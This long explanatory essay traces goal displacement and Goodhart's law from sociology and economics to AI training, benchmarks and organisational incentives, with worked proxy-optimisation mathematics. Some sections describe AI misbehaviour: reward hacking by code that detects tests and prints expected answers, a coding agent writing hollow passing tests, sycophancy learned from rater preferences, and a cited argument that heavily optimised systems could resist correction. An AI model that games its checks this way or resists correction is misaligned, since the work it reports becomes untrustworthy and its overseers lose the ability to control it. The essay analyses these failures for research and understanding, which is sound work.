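# Goal displacement in AI development: how optimisation targets drift away from what stakeholders intended

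## What goal displacement means and where it can happen in AI

Goal displacement occurs when a means or a measure comes to govern decisions in place of the purpose for which people adopted it. Sociologists developed the idea in the first half of the twentieth century by studying political parties, trade unions and government offices. For example, a party builds an organisation to win reforms, then some years later gives up reforms to protect the organisation. Similarly, an office writes rules to treat people fairly, but its clerks come to defend the rules even when they lead to unfair treatment.

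Goal displacement matters for artificial intelligence because developers build AI systems largely by choosing a number and trying to increase it. The number may be a training score, a rank on a public test, the hours people spend with a product, or a company's revenue. Increasing it was meant to serve some further purpose, such as useful answers, scientific understanding or a benefit to the public. The people whose purposes an AI system or research programme is supposed to serve are its stakeholders, who include users, funders, researchers, employees, shareholders and the public. Their purposes are hard to measure, but a number that stands in for one, called a proxy, is usually easy to measure.

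### Michels and Merton

Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist and disenchanted member of the German Social Democratic Party, published *Political Parties* in 1911. In *Oligarchy*, a set of translated extracts from that book, he first concedes that workers need organisation, because a single worker is defenceless against an employer. But ten thousand members cannot debate in one room, so they delegate. The delegates' work then grows complicated and passes to salaried specialists. From 1906 the German socialists ran a school in Berlin to train such people. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labour movement and another 49 found posts in it as soon as the course ended. The other 40 had to go back to manual labour.

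Leaders thus come to depend on the organisation's survival for their income. Tolbert and Hiatt explain in *On Organizations and Oligarchies* that such leaders grow reluctant to do anything that might lead the state to break it up, which gives those in a revolutionary party a reason to put off the revolution. Michels also recorded how party members justified the change. They believed organisation was the only road to socialism, so they came to regard it as the revolutionary content of the party and preferred to give up internal democracy where the two clashed.

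The drift towards rule by officials is a tendency rather than the "iron law" Michels called it, because there is at least one clear exception. The International Typographical Union, a printers' union, kept two rival internal parties and changed its leading officers fairly often. Tolbert and Hiatt list several possible causes, including the small difference in pay between officials and ordinary members, but concede that nobody can separate their effects.

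The American sociologist Robert Merton made "displacement of goals" the central concept of a 1940 article on bureaucracy. Blau, Perrow and colleagues, in *Organizations*, an encyclopedia survey of the field, summarise the argument, which runs in four steps:

1. An organisation needs its officials to act consistently and impartially, so it lays down rules and insists on strict discipline in following them.
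2. Officials who live under that discipline come to value the procedure for its own sake and stop thinking of it as a means.
3. A situation comes up that the rules do not fit, and the officials apply the rules anyway.
4. The discipline that was meant to make the office efficient now makes it less so.

Michels's officials have salaries to protect, but Merton's clerk may be perfectly conscientious and need not gain anything. Both types will appear in AI development, where some substitutions make somebody money and others come from a procedure that everyone follows in good faith. Blau and colleagues point out that many organisations would fall into disorder if employees dropped the rules whenever their own reading of the purpose suggested it. Following a rule is therefore not a fault in itself, and the damage begins at the third step.

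### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

People who write about AI more often cite Goodhart's law, which has a different origin. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, estimated how much money the British public wanted to hold at given incomes and interest rates, and found the relationship quite stable. The Bank used this finding as one argument for abolishing direct limits on lending, since interest rates alone could keep money under control if the relationship held. The limits ended in 1971, and in 1972 and 1973 lending and the broad measure of money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. In the memoir *Whither Now?* Goodhart puts much of the blame for the relationship's breakdown on the reform itself, which set banks competing for deposits with ever higher interest rates, until some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money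 they had borrowed.

A narrower measure of money, on which the Bank relied less, stayed predictable. Something similar happened in most developed countries in those years, and the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred measure. This observation prompted what *Whither Now?* calls a "jocular footnote" in a 1975 conference paper. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reproduces its claim that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *What is Goodhart’s Law?* (Steele, 1999) stresses that the regularity may be quite genuine and yet depend on the institutions in place when the economists collected their data.

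The psychologist Donald Campbell arrived at a similar law in the same decade through his work on evaluating social programmes. He wrote that the more decision-makers use a social indicator, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of his examples, from Texarkana, private contractors taught disadvantaged children and were paid according to the pupils' gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. They argued that they had delivered the higher score on that test that the contract defined as the goal.

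The version most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." One of Strathern's examples was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes one student from another. Strathern credited the link with Goodhart to an essay by K. Hoskin, so the slogan is two steps removed from the footnote about money.

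Goodhart's law, in both its original form and Strathern's wording, describes a measure losing its meaning, while goal displacement describes a change in what people and institutions pursue. Either can happen without the other. The Bank of England still wanted stable money after the relationship it relied on failed, and it returned to direct controls in late 1973. Merton's clerk loses sight of the purpose without any statistic being involved. Campbell's law covers some of both, since its second half concerns damage to the work itself. The two problems occur together when an institution keeps pursuing a number that no longer tracks anything. Manheim and Garrabrant sort the statistical problem into four mechanisms by which selection or interference can break the link between a proxy and a goal.

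### Rewards, ratings and benchmarks

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing. The training software compares each prediction with the actual text and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right continuation more likely. After a very large number of these adjustments, the model can write fluently on most subjects, but nothing so far has pushed it towards answering questions helpfully.

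Developers use human ratings for that. The model writes two answers to the same question and a person picks the better one. Since people are slow and expensive, developers collect many of these choices and train a second program, the reward model, to predict them. It gives each answer a score, and a wider gap between two scores means a higher predicted probability that people would prefer the higher-scoring answer. The language model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model further to make high-scoring kinds of answer more common. They usually add a penalty to keep it from changing too much. The "reward" is only a number used to guide these adjustments, not a payment the model receives.

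Training therefore reflects the user's interests only indirectly. A rater with a few minutes judges responses on the user's behalf, and the reward model is trained to predict the rater's judgements. If raters cannot check a medical claim but prefer a confident tone, the reward model will learn to score confidence highly. If they like being told they are right, training can produce sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. For some tasks, developers can replace raters with a program that checks whether a sum is correct or whether computer code passes its tests. This avoids the raters' weaknesses, but training is still affected by any weaknesses in the check.

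People use benchmarks to compare finished systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a thousand exam questions with an answer key. Because every system faces the same questions, a laboratory can publish a single score that anyone can rank against others. How well that score reflects the ability the benchmark claims to measure is called construct validity. For example, a model that was trained on the questions may score well on a "reasoning" benchmark from memory, much as the Texarkana pupils did.

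### Four levels

A substitute can take over from the intended goal at four levels of AI development, the first of which is the training of a model. Suppose developers want code that works and reward the model whenever its code passes a set of tests. Code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers earns the same reward as code that does the job, so training reinforces it just as readily. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Merton's clerk may once have known what the rule was for, but a model in training may never have had the developers' purpose, because only the score entered the training. The score displaces the developers' intention in the sense that it determines which behaviour training reinforces.

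The second level is the product. A team that wants its chatbot to help people tests two versions on users and releases the one that more of them return to the following week. If flattery brings people back, the team releases the more flattering version, even though nobody on the team chose flattery as a goal.

In a research field, the substitute goal is often a higher benchmark score. Researchers build a benchmark to understand some ability, but after a while reviewers and funders begin to ask for higher scores. A doctoral student who can either explain why a method works or raise its score by two points will learn that the higher score is more likely to get a paper published.

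Michels's argument applies most directly to the company. A laboratory that sets out to benefit the public needs chips and staff, so it needs investors, and therefore revenue. Revenue is an indispensable means, as organisation was for the German socialists. It has displaced the original goal when managers judge the public benefit by its effect on revenue.

The levels are connected. A company's need for subscribers can determine which metric the product team tracks, and that metric can determine which answers are rewarded in training. But evidence of goal displacement at one level is weaker evidence of it at another. If a model cheats on its tests in an experiment, we learn little about whether the company that built it has lost sight of its mission, because a company that is still pursuing its mission can also train a model that cheats.

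### A test for displacement

A case counts as goal displacement if it has a stated original goal, a substitute that governs decisions, and a gap between the two.

The stated goal may be in a charter, in the paper that introduced a benchmark, or in the instructions to raters. Without a stated goal, a critic can accuse anyone of betraying a purpose that the critic invented. Blau and colleagues complain that many examples of displacement in the older literature do not concern goals at all. In some, the organisation was still pursuing its aim, but by clumsy or outdated means. In others, the researcher judged performance by an unrealistic standard.

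To check the second condition, one has to look at what an organisation does. Blau and colleagues distinguish an organisation's official goals from its "operative" ones, which show in the policies it actually carries out. Their example is a general hospital in which control passed from the trustees to the doctors and then to the administrators. The official statements changed only gradually, while the hospital turned from serving poor Jewish patients to serving middle-class Jews and gentiles, and research became more important relative to teaching. In AI, the corresponding evidence is which version of a model a company releases, what it promotes people for and which projects it cuts. An optimisation target is the quantity that a training process, team or company actually works to raise, even if this differs from the stated mission.

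The gap between the goal and its substitute is the hardest part of goal displacement to establish, because it requires evidence about the goal that does not come from the substitute. People adopted the substitute because such evidence was scarce. A team can be obsessed with its score without displacing its goal, as long as usefulness rises along with the score.

A bad measure that nobody optimises fails the second condition. Campbell noticed that people in Chicago trusted the census more than the election returns, although voting had elaborate safeguards, while the census had hardly any and was known to miss many young black men. He thought this was because jobs, money and power depended on the votes, whereas politicians had until recently made no use of the census figures. The census was inaccurate, but there was little reason to corrupt it. A flawed benchmark in a paper's appendix is in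 much the same position until a laboratory starts using it to choose models.

An open and legitimate change of goal is different from goal displacement. The March of Dimes began in the 1930s as a campaign against polio and mobilised thousands of volunteers to raise money for research, which produced a vaccine in the 1950s. By then, as Tolbert and Hiatt recount, the organisation had a full-time staff and long-term contracts, and instead of disbanding it took up birth defects. The staff may have wanted to keep their jobs, and Tolbert and Hiatt suspect something similar. But the organisation changed its stated goal along with its work, so donors could see what they were paying for and stop if they disagreed. If a company rewrites its mission after years of steering by revenue, it closes the gap between its stated and actual goals from then on, but the earlier years still count as displacement.

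## The mathematics of optimising a proxy

An imperfect proxy can still be worth pursuing. How far it is worth pursuing depends largely on the errors of the highest scorers, and a little algebra makes this precise. Suppose developers choose among many candidates, which might be trained models, answers to a question or recommendation algorithms. Each candidate has a true value G, the goal, which nobody can observe directly, and a score M, the proxy. The discrepancy ξ (the Greek letter xi) is whatever separates the two:

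M = G + ξ

A candidate with a positive ξ looks better than it is. In the simplest form of optimisation, developers keep only the candidates that score above some threshold, or only the top one. They optimise harder by raising the threshold or by drawing more candidates. Some AI systems answer questions this way, using "best-of-n" selection, in which a language model writes n answers and the user sees the one that a reward model scores highest.

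### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant call their four mechanisms regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Selecting for a high score on any imperfect measure selects for luck as well as merit, an effect called regressional Goodhart. If a laboratory trains many versions of a model and keeps the one with the best benchmark score, that version is probably good, but it probably also had some luck with the questions. Its true quality therefore tends to be lower than its score suggests.

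Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the proxy outside the range in which anyone checked it. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so a rule that links its readings to storm damage fails in the worst storms. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how reward models similarly break down on outputs unlike their training data, where superficial features dominate the score. If raters compared only answers of 100 to 300 words, and the longer ones were usually better, the reward model may still reward length at 3,000 words.

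Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes to raise a measure and the intervention itself breaks the measure's connection with the goal. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent told to add tests. Tests are a sign of good code because careful programmers usually write them, but the agent can write tests that pass without doing any of the careful work.

A recommendation algorithm can break the connection between proxy and goal by changing its users' tastes. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses a toy model to simulate 100,000 versions of an algorithm that suggests items to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The proxy was an estimate of the user's satisfaction that gave the user's original taste ten times its true weight, and so underestimated this drift. Across all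 versions, proxy and goal had a correlation of 0.8, so the proxy would have passed most ordinary checks. Yet the version with the highest estimated satisfaction had a true satisfaction score of 986, while the best version scored 56,539.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with aims of its own. For example, someone selling a false cure may know that a platform promotes whatever gets clicks. They can fill it with posts that people click on, which the platform's optimisation then spreads. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also raise the possibility that attackers could plant data to make a proxy's errors more extreme.

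### Picking the best of 1,000 models

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 candidate models. Their true quality G follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error ξ in their benchmark scores has the same distribution and is independent of G, so good and bad models are equally likely to score above their true quality.

The variances add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score averages about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6. Since true quality G and noise ξ have the same distribution, each contributes on average half of the winner's score, or about 2.3.

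This is still a good way to choose. A model picked at random would have an expected quality of 0, and even a laboratory that could see G directly would get only 3.24. Searching a million candidates raises the winner's score to about 6.9 and its true quality to about 3.4. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives the general rule that, with normal errors, the gain in score grows roughly as √(2 ln N), where N is the number of candidates, and a fixed share of the gain is real. That share is the square of the correlation between M and G. It is one half here, and the laboratory needs a better benchmark to raise it.

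The next case changes only the shape of the error distribution. The error ξ still has a mean of 0, but it now follows a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to keep the standard deviation at 1. This distribution has heavy tails, meaning extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. An error above 8 is about eight times rarer than an error above 4, compared with about fifty billion times rarer under the normal distribution.

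The winner among 1,000 models now has an average score of about 8, but its expected true quality is only about 0.7, compared with above 1 for the winner among thirty. A larger search therefore makes the choice worse. With a million candidates, the average score rises to around 80 and the expected true quality drops to about 0.06, barely better than a random pick.

To see why, take a model that scores 20. It might be an average model with G = 0 and an error of 20, or a very good one with G = 2 and an error of 18. Models with G = 2 are about seven times rarer than average ones. Under normal errors, an error of 18 is more than a quadrillion times as likely as an error of 20, so the very good model is by far the more likely explanation. Under the heavy-tailed distribution, an error of 18 is only about one and a half times as likely, which is too little to offset the rarity of very good models.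 The average model is then the more likely explanation, and the high score is evidence of a large error but of almost nothing else.

### Weak, strong and benign effects

Several theorems extend the example to other distributions. In most of their theorems, El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume that ξ is independent of G and study how the correlation between M and G among the top scorers changes as selection becomes stricter. They call the effect weak if that correlation falls to zero, which makes further optimisation useless, and strong if it turns negative, which makes further optimisation harmful. Power-law errors, whose probability shrinks only as a fixed power of their size, can produce the strong effect. As a rough guide, if measure and goal have a correlation of 0.9 across all candidates, keeping fewer than the top 49% can be counter-productive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation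 of about 0.99995. But when the goal has heavier tails than the error, the top scorers are the best candidates.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, classify outcomes by what happens to the goal itself. In their scheme:

- the effect is benign if M loses its correlation with G among the top scorers but their average G still rises to its maximum;
- it is weak if the average G stays below some level short of the maximum;
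- it is strong if the average G sinks to its minimum.

The example with normal errors is benign because models that score above 4.6 are nearly all good, even though the score is a poor guide to which of them is best. The heavy-tailed example counts as weak under these definitions because more searching lowers quality, but only to the average.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of the two examples. The results depend a good deal on the assumptions, so the table lists the main ones.

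| Theorem from | Goal G | Discrepancy ξ | Average G of the top scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential, independent of G | Rises, then levels off |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law with finite variance, independent of G | Rises, then falls back to the overall average |
| Kwa and colleagues | Finite mean, no upper limit | Tail thinner than any exponential, independent of G | Grows without limit |
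| Kwa and colleagues | Finite mean, tail sufficiently thinner than that of ξ | Subexponential (a broad class of heavy tails), independent of G | Returns to the overall average |
| Majka and El-Mhamdi | Normal, with a larger variance than ξ | Jointly normal with G, whatever their correlation | Grows without limit |
| Majka and El-Mhamdi | Exponential | Power law, with large errors likelier where G is small | Falls to its minimum |

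All of these results concern selection above a threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that in training, the usual penalty for changing a language model too much may not prevent failure. If the original model's rewards have heavy tails, some trained model can get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no penalty and no gain in usefulness. For example, one absurd output that scores a million, produced once in 100,000 conversations, adds 10 to the average reward while hardly changing the model's behaviour. This result does not require independence, but it shows only that such a model exists, not that training would find it. The method of optimisation also matters. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), best-of-n selection avoids the severe form of this failure for a class of moderately heavy tails.

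### When the error depends on the goal

Kwa and colleagues concede that reward models seem to violate the convenient assumption of independence. For instance, a confident wrong answer and a confident right one have different kinds of error.

Dependence between G and ξ changes little if the two are jointly normal. An extra point of score then predicts the same change in quality at every level, so a proxy that starts out positively correlated with the goal never turns harmful. The condition that G varies more than ξ, which Majka and El-Mhamdi require, guarantees that this correlation is positive. Without it, ξ can move so strongly against G that M is negatively correlated with G from the start, though checking the overall correlation would reveal this.

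Outside this case, thin tails are no longer a safeguard. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which G is normal and only candidates within one standard deviation of the average have any error. Those errors are normal, with mean zero at every level of quality. Under strict selection, nearly all the top scorers come from this group, so their true quality cannot rise far above average, however high the threshold. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for normal errors whose spread varies with G. Extreme scores then come from whichever level of quality has the noisiest scores. If the worst candidates have the noisiest scores, the winner is worse than a random pick.

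A version for questions with right and wrong answers comes from Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. Suppose a reward model gives right answers a higher average score than wrong ones, but the scores of wrong answers vary more. With a few answers to choose from, the difference in averages decides, and selection helps. With many, the difference in spread decides, and the top score usually belongs to a wrong answer. The crossover comes at roughly

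n* = exp[(μ₁ − μ₂)² / 2(σ₂ − σ₁)²]

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation for right answers, and μ₂ and σ₂ are those for wrong ones. If the means are one point apart and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25, n* is about 3,000. If the wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, it is about 7. A modest change in the spread of the errors thus decides whether developers would ever notice the problem.

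Heavy tails and dependence together can do more damage than either alone. In the exponential example of Majka and El-Mhamdi, G has an average of 1 and a minimum of 0. Independent heavy-tailed errors would bring the top scorers' average G back to 1, but because the errors are largest where G is small, strict selection drives it towards 0. The fall is faster when the errors have a thinner tail, the reverse of the usual pattern. This is a single, specially built example, so it shows only that such a fall is possible. El-Mhamdi and Hoang built a worse example, in which the goal has no lower limit and strict selection makes it infinitely bad. The errors in that example average zero and have the same variance at every level of G, so these two common checks would not reveal the problem.

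### The argument for a limit on optimisation

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses these theorems to argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on how hard they optimise. Training never produces a model that fully satisfies its formal objective, because data, computing power and model size are finite. The objective is also only a proxy for what the developers want. Some discrepancy is therefore inevitable, and since nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can know the tails of the discrepancy or the point at which optimisation turns harmful. The paper concludes that developers should stop early, with a margin of safety, or restrict the model's capacity. Otherwise, it argues, capable systems that act on their own could come to resist correction, and people would lose control of them.

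It is hard to dispute that some discrepancy will remain. But Maier and colleagues also treat the strong effect as the plausible default, partly because they hold that avoiding it requires ξ to have a thinner tail than G. The theorems do not establish that requirement. A goal that is uniform between 0 and 1 has no tail, yet exponential errors only make it level off, and Gui and colleagues prove that a bounded goal keeps improving towards its maximum when the errors are independent and normal. Maier and colleagues also argue that a proxy leaves out many dimensions of human preferences, so the discrepancy can grow in many directions. This is plausible, but it is a judgement about AI systems that the theorems cannot establish.

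The mathematics does support a more modest case for caution. Gui and colleagues show that a fault confined to the top 0.1% of scores has little effect on best-of-n selection until n approaches 1,000. A laboratory may see steady improvement when it tests its reward model on pools of 100 answers, but this doesn't show that the model will be reliable on pools of 10,000.

### Goals that the proxy leaves out

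In the model M = G + ξ, harm comes from errors in the score. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth examines how harm can arise without randomness when a proxy omits part of the goal and resources are limited.

Neth starts from a model by the computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in which a state of the world is a list of features, each with a lowest possible level. True utility depends on all the features, but the proxy counts only some. Every feature has a cost, and the budget is fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that anyone who maximises the proxy ends up with all the omitted features at their lowest levels. If one of them were any higher, the optimiser could cut it, spend the savings on a feature that the proxy counts, and score better. The proof assumes that cost and proxy utility are continuous and increase strictly with each feature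 they cover, and that the process converges on a state that maximises the proxy.

In Neth's example the features are happiness, x, and beauty, y. True utility is x + y, neither feature can go below 0, and the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state within this budget has about 3.32 units of each, for a total of 6.64. Someone who can measure only happiness, and so maximises it alone, ends up with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. This is a loss of 1.75 in true utility if they started with 3 units of each, but a gain of 0.25 if they started with 2 units of each. Optimising a proxy that omits one of the two features can therefore still increase true utility.

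It takes a further condition to show that maximising the proxy is harmful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed one called Compactness. Roughly, among the states that the budget allows, those above any given level of utility must form a closed and bounded set. Neth objects that Compactness is too weak in one respect, because it holds in the example even when the starting point is 2 units of each and the proxy helps. It is also too strong, since it rules out any utility function with a floor, and proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes two other conditions:

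- **Minimal Balance:** in every affordable state where true utility is at its maximum, at least one omitted feature is above its lowest level. If this holds, maximising the proxy cannot lead to the best outcome.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its lowest level today, and every affordable state in which it is at its lowest level is worse than today. If this holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than they were at the start.

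Actual Balance is the more demanding condition, and it describes many real cases. A university department that counts publications may gain by publishing more papers that are each slightly less significant. But if their significance falls to the minimum, no number of papers will make up for the loss.

This creates a dilemma for decision theory, the study of rational choice, which advises people to maximise utility. A utility function broad enough to cover everything they value is too complicated to write down. A narrow one, such as money, is usable but open to proxy failure. Neth considers three ways out:

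1. People could simply keep their preferences consistent, in which case they count as maximising some utility function without having to write it down. But consistent preferences can be terrible ones, and an AI system could satisfy every axiom while harming everyone.
2. They could keep changing the proxy so that it always covers the right features. To do that they would have to measure every feature and know how much each one matters, and if they could do that they would hardly need a proxy.
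3. They could stop whenever things start to get worse. This requires only a sense of direction, but even that may be hard to come by if the harm is delayed or has several causes.

Neth concludes that any procedure for maximising a fixed quantity, including cost-benefit analysis, is often self-defeating in the long run. The argument challenges the use of decision theory's axioms as practical instructions, not the axioms themselves. It also implies a rule for when better measurement is worthwhile. In the example, maximising happiness alone yields 2.39 fewer units of utility than the best affordable state, so it would be worth giving up as much as 2.39 units to pursue happiness and beauty together.

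Two of the assumptions limit the argument's scope. It concerns only the end state, so it does not establish how soon the harm arrives, and Neth accepts that a proxy may do good in the meantime. It also assumes that every omitted feature uses up part of the budget, but some features of AI systems may support one another. For example, if clear reasoning makes a model's answers more accurate, training for accuracy alone need not make its reasoning less clear.

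### Is the law overstated?

Optimising many proxies advances the goal over the whole range in which people use them, which contradicts the popular form of Goodhart's law. In the example with normal errors, the benchmark remained a useful measure after it became a target. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of catastrophic risks, also concedes that the four mechanisms do not imply that every proxy becomes harmful, or that stronger optimisation always reduces performance. "Goldilocks' Law", a theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), states that under a mild condition, some proxy will improve on the status quo if the system optimising it is limited enough, however little information developers convey about what they want. The same proxy leads to catastrophe if the system is sufficiently capable.

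Some evidence suggests that benign conditions are common. Kwa and colleagues examined how two openly available reward models, one small and one medium-sized, scored thousands of texts, and found the scores consistent with thin tails. Gui and colleagues studied 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers to each question. They found few failures among the top scores, all in code generation.

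The objection is therefore right about the slogan, but people tend to widen the range in which they use a proxy. A reward model that works well for choosing among 32 answers may later serve as a training target, which puts it under far more optimisation pressure. Thin-tailed scores offer little reassurance either, because other researchers' experiments have found that true quality falls under heavy optimisation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those reward models were not independent of quality.

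Theory cannot show which assumptions about tails and dependence hold in practice. Developers can plot the distribution of a reward model's scores without knowing which answers are good, but thin-tailed scores only suggest thin-tailed errors. To learn how errors relate to quality among the highest-scoring outputs, someone has to judge those outputs without using the proxy. Gui and colleagues could do this because a program can check whether code runs or a sum is correct. No such program exists for goals such as sound advice or public benefit, so people have to examine closely what the top-scoring systems do.

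## Why organisations reward what they can measure

Examining top-scoring systems closely takes skilled people and a lot of time, whereas producing a score takes very little effort once the test exists. This explains why organisations collect scores, but not why they would use them to set pay or choose whom to fund when they know the scores leave things out. The main theories disagree about whether the people trying to raise a score still remember what it was for.

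### One measured task and one unmeasured task

Economists study incentives with principal-agent models, in which an employer (the principal) pays a worker (the agent) whose effort the employer cannot see. In the older models the worker had a single task, so a stronger reward always produced more useful work. The only drawback was that pay based on noisy results exposed the worker to risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the worker several tasks. They had in mind a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and writing and drill the basic skills tested instead.

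Suppose an engineer at an AI laboratory has ten hours and spends *a* of them raising a benchmark score and *b* looking for faults that the benchmark misses. The manager measures only *a*, but the value of the work is √(*ab*), so neither activity is worth anything without the other. An even split gives a metric of 5 and a value of 5. If the engineer spends nine hours on the benchmark and one looking for faults, the metric rises to 9 and the value falls to 3.

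Most of the value is lost in the later shifts of time towards the measured task. Moving from five hours on each task to six on the measured one and four on the other raises the metric by a fifth, from 5 to 6, and lowers the value by only 2%, from 5 to 4.9. A manager who checked at that point would find little wrong. Moving the last hour to the measured task eliminates all the remaining value.

How far the engineer shifts towards the benchmark depends on the size of the bonus and how much the engineer cares about the work. Suppose the engineer tries to maximise √(*ab*) plus a bonus of *k* for each hour on the benchmark. With *k* = 0.2, the engineer spends about six hours on the benchmark and four on the other work. With *k* = 1.33, the split is nine hours to one. An engineer who cares only about the bonus, and finds both kinds of work equally tiring, will spend all ten hours on the benchmark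 however small the bonus is.

With the hours fixed at ten, a bonus can only do harm. In practice it may also get people to work more. If it drew out two extra hours and the engineer split the twelve into nine and three, the value would be 5.2, slightly better than with no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus weighs this gain against the diversion of effort:

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

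Here α is the bonus per unit of measured output, B₁ is the value of a little more measured work, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it. C₁₂ is the extra burden that more of one task adds to the other. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the noise in the measure.

Suppose the noise is zero and B₁, B₂, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are all 1. If the tasks do not compete for the worker's energy (C₁₂ = 0), the best bonus is 1, the full value of the measured work. The best bonus falls to 0.5 when C₁₂ is 0.5, and to 0.1 when C₁₂ is 0.9. It falls even though the measure is perfectly accurate, because a larger bonus would draw effort away from the other task, which nobody can measure. If doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should exceed 1. The formula applies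 only if the worker does some of both tasks, so the worker must have some reason besides the bonus to do the unmeasured one.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best bonus is sometimes zero. In their example, a builder is renovating a house, and the owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the builder doesn't mind working up to a certain number of hours, finds an hour on either task equally tiring, and produces nothing of value if the unmeasured task gets no time. On a fixed fee, the builder is willing to divide those hours as the owner asks. With any bonus for punctuality, the builder spends all those hours on finishing on time, and the job becomes worthless. The best bonus is zero even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

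The model also accounts for some facts about ordinary firms. Makers of electronic components employ their own salespeople in some districts and use independent agents in others. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard managers thought it was to measure each person's sales. In fast food, franchise holders pay royalties of at most 10% of sales, while managers of near-identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that such a bonus would lead employed managers to neglect the long-term value of a business they do not own. These facts were already known when the theory appeared, so they support it less strongly than a successful forecast would.

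Their other remedy is to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. The employer can then pay the first person by results without drawing effort away from the other tasks. A laboratory could apply this by assigning some engineers to raise scores and others to look for faults.

### Benchmarks as pay schemes

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, apply the multitask model to AI benchmarks. The benchmark's designer takes the employer's place and decides how much each question counts. A laboratory responds by spending money where it expects the total score to rise most. For a benchmark with one question, the best weight is

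v = w · x / (x + rs)

where w is the social value of better performance, x is how much improvement a given effort buys, s is the random variation in results and r is the laboratory's dislike of risk. If x equals rs, the question should count for half its social value. A noisy question deserves less weight because a cautious laboratory will not invest much in a gain that may fail to show up. Most benchmarks ignore these differences and simply average all the questions.

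To see what equal weighting rewards, Haupt and colleagues estimated the three quantities for a standard collection of test questions. They based social value on a survey in which 1,500 workers said which tasks they wanted AI to take over or help with. On the automation measure, only 6% of the collection's weight fell on activities where workers welcomed AI both taking over and helping. Each of the 52 mathematics questions in this comparison did worse on both counts than at least one general-knowledge question. The survey left out scientists' uses, consumers' interests and safety, so this result doesn't settle how valuable mathematics questions are.

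Haupt and colleagues estimated that supervised fine-tuning, or further training on example answers, was the cheapest way to improve performance on half the questions. For 14%, the cheapest way was more of the initial training on general text, and those questions typically cost 29 times as much to improve. Weighting all questions equally therefore gives laboratories a reason to work on the ones that fine-tuning can improve cheaply. The researchers inferred this from costs in small models and did not observe how any laboratory spends its budget.

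### Value capture

In the multitask model, the worker and the employer both know that the neglected task matters, and the employer would weaken the bonus on learning how much harm it did. The model therefore explains the harm better than it explains why sensible organisations put up with it for years.

In the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's explanation, people do lose sight of the goal. In what Nguyen calls value capture, a person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that supplies a simplified version of them, usually a number, which then comes to guide the person's decisions. For example, someone buys a step counter to become healthier, and some months later turns down a swim because it would add no steps. Merton's clerk reaches a similar result, but through discipline. Value capture needs no supervisor, because a number is attractive in itself, since people can see from it at once whether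 they are doing well.

Neth agrees that something goes wrong in such cases but doubts that distortion alone is the problem, since every proxy distorts and some are still worth using. But a captured person, who has come to measure health in steps, also has no separate standard for deciding when to stop, whereas someone who uses the step counter as a tool can ignore it when a knee starts to hurt. Neth's most practical advice, to stop optimising when things get worse, depends on having such a standard.

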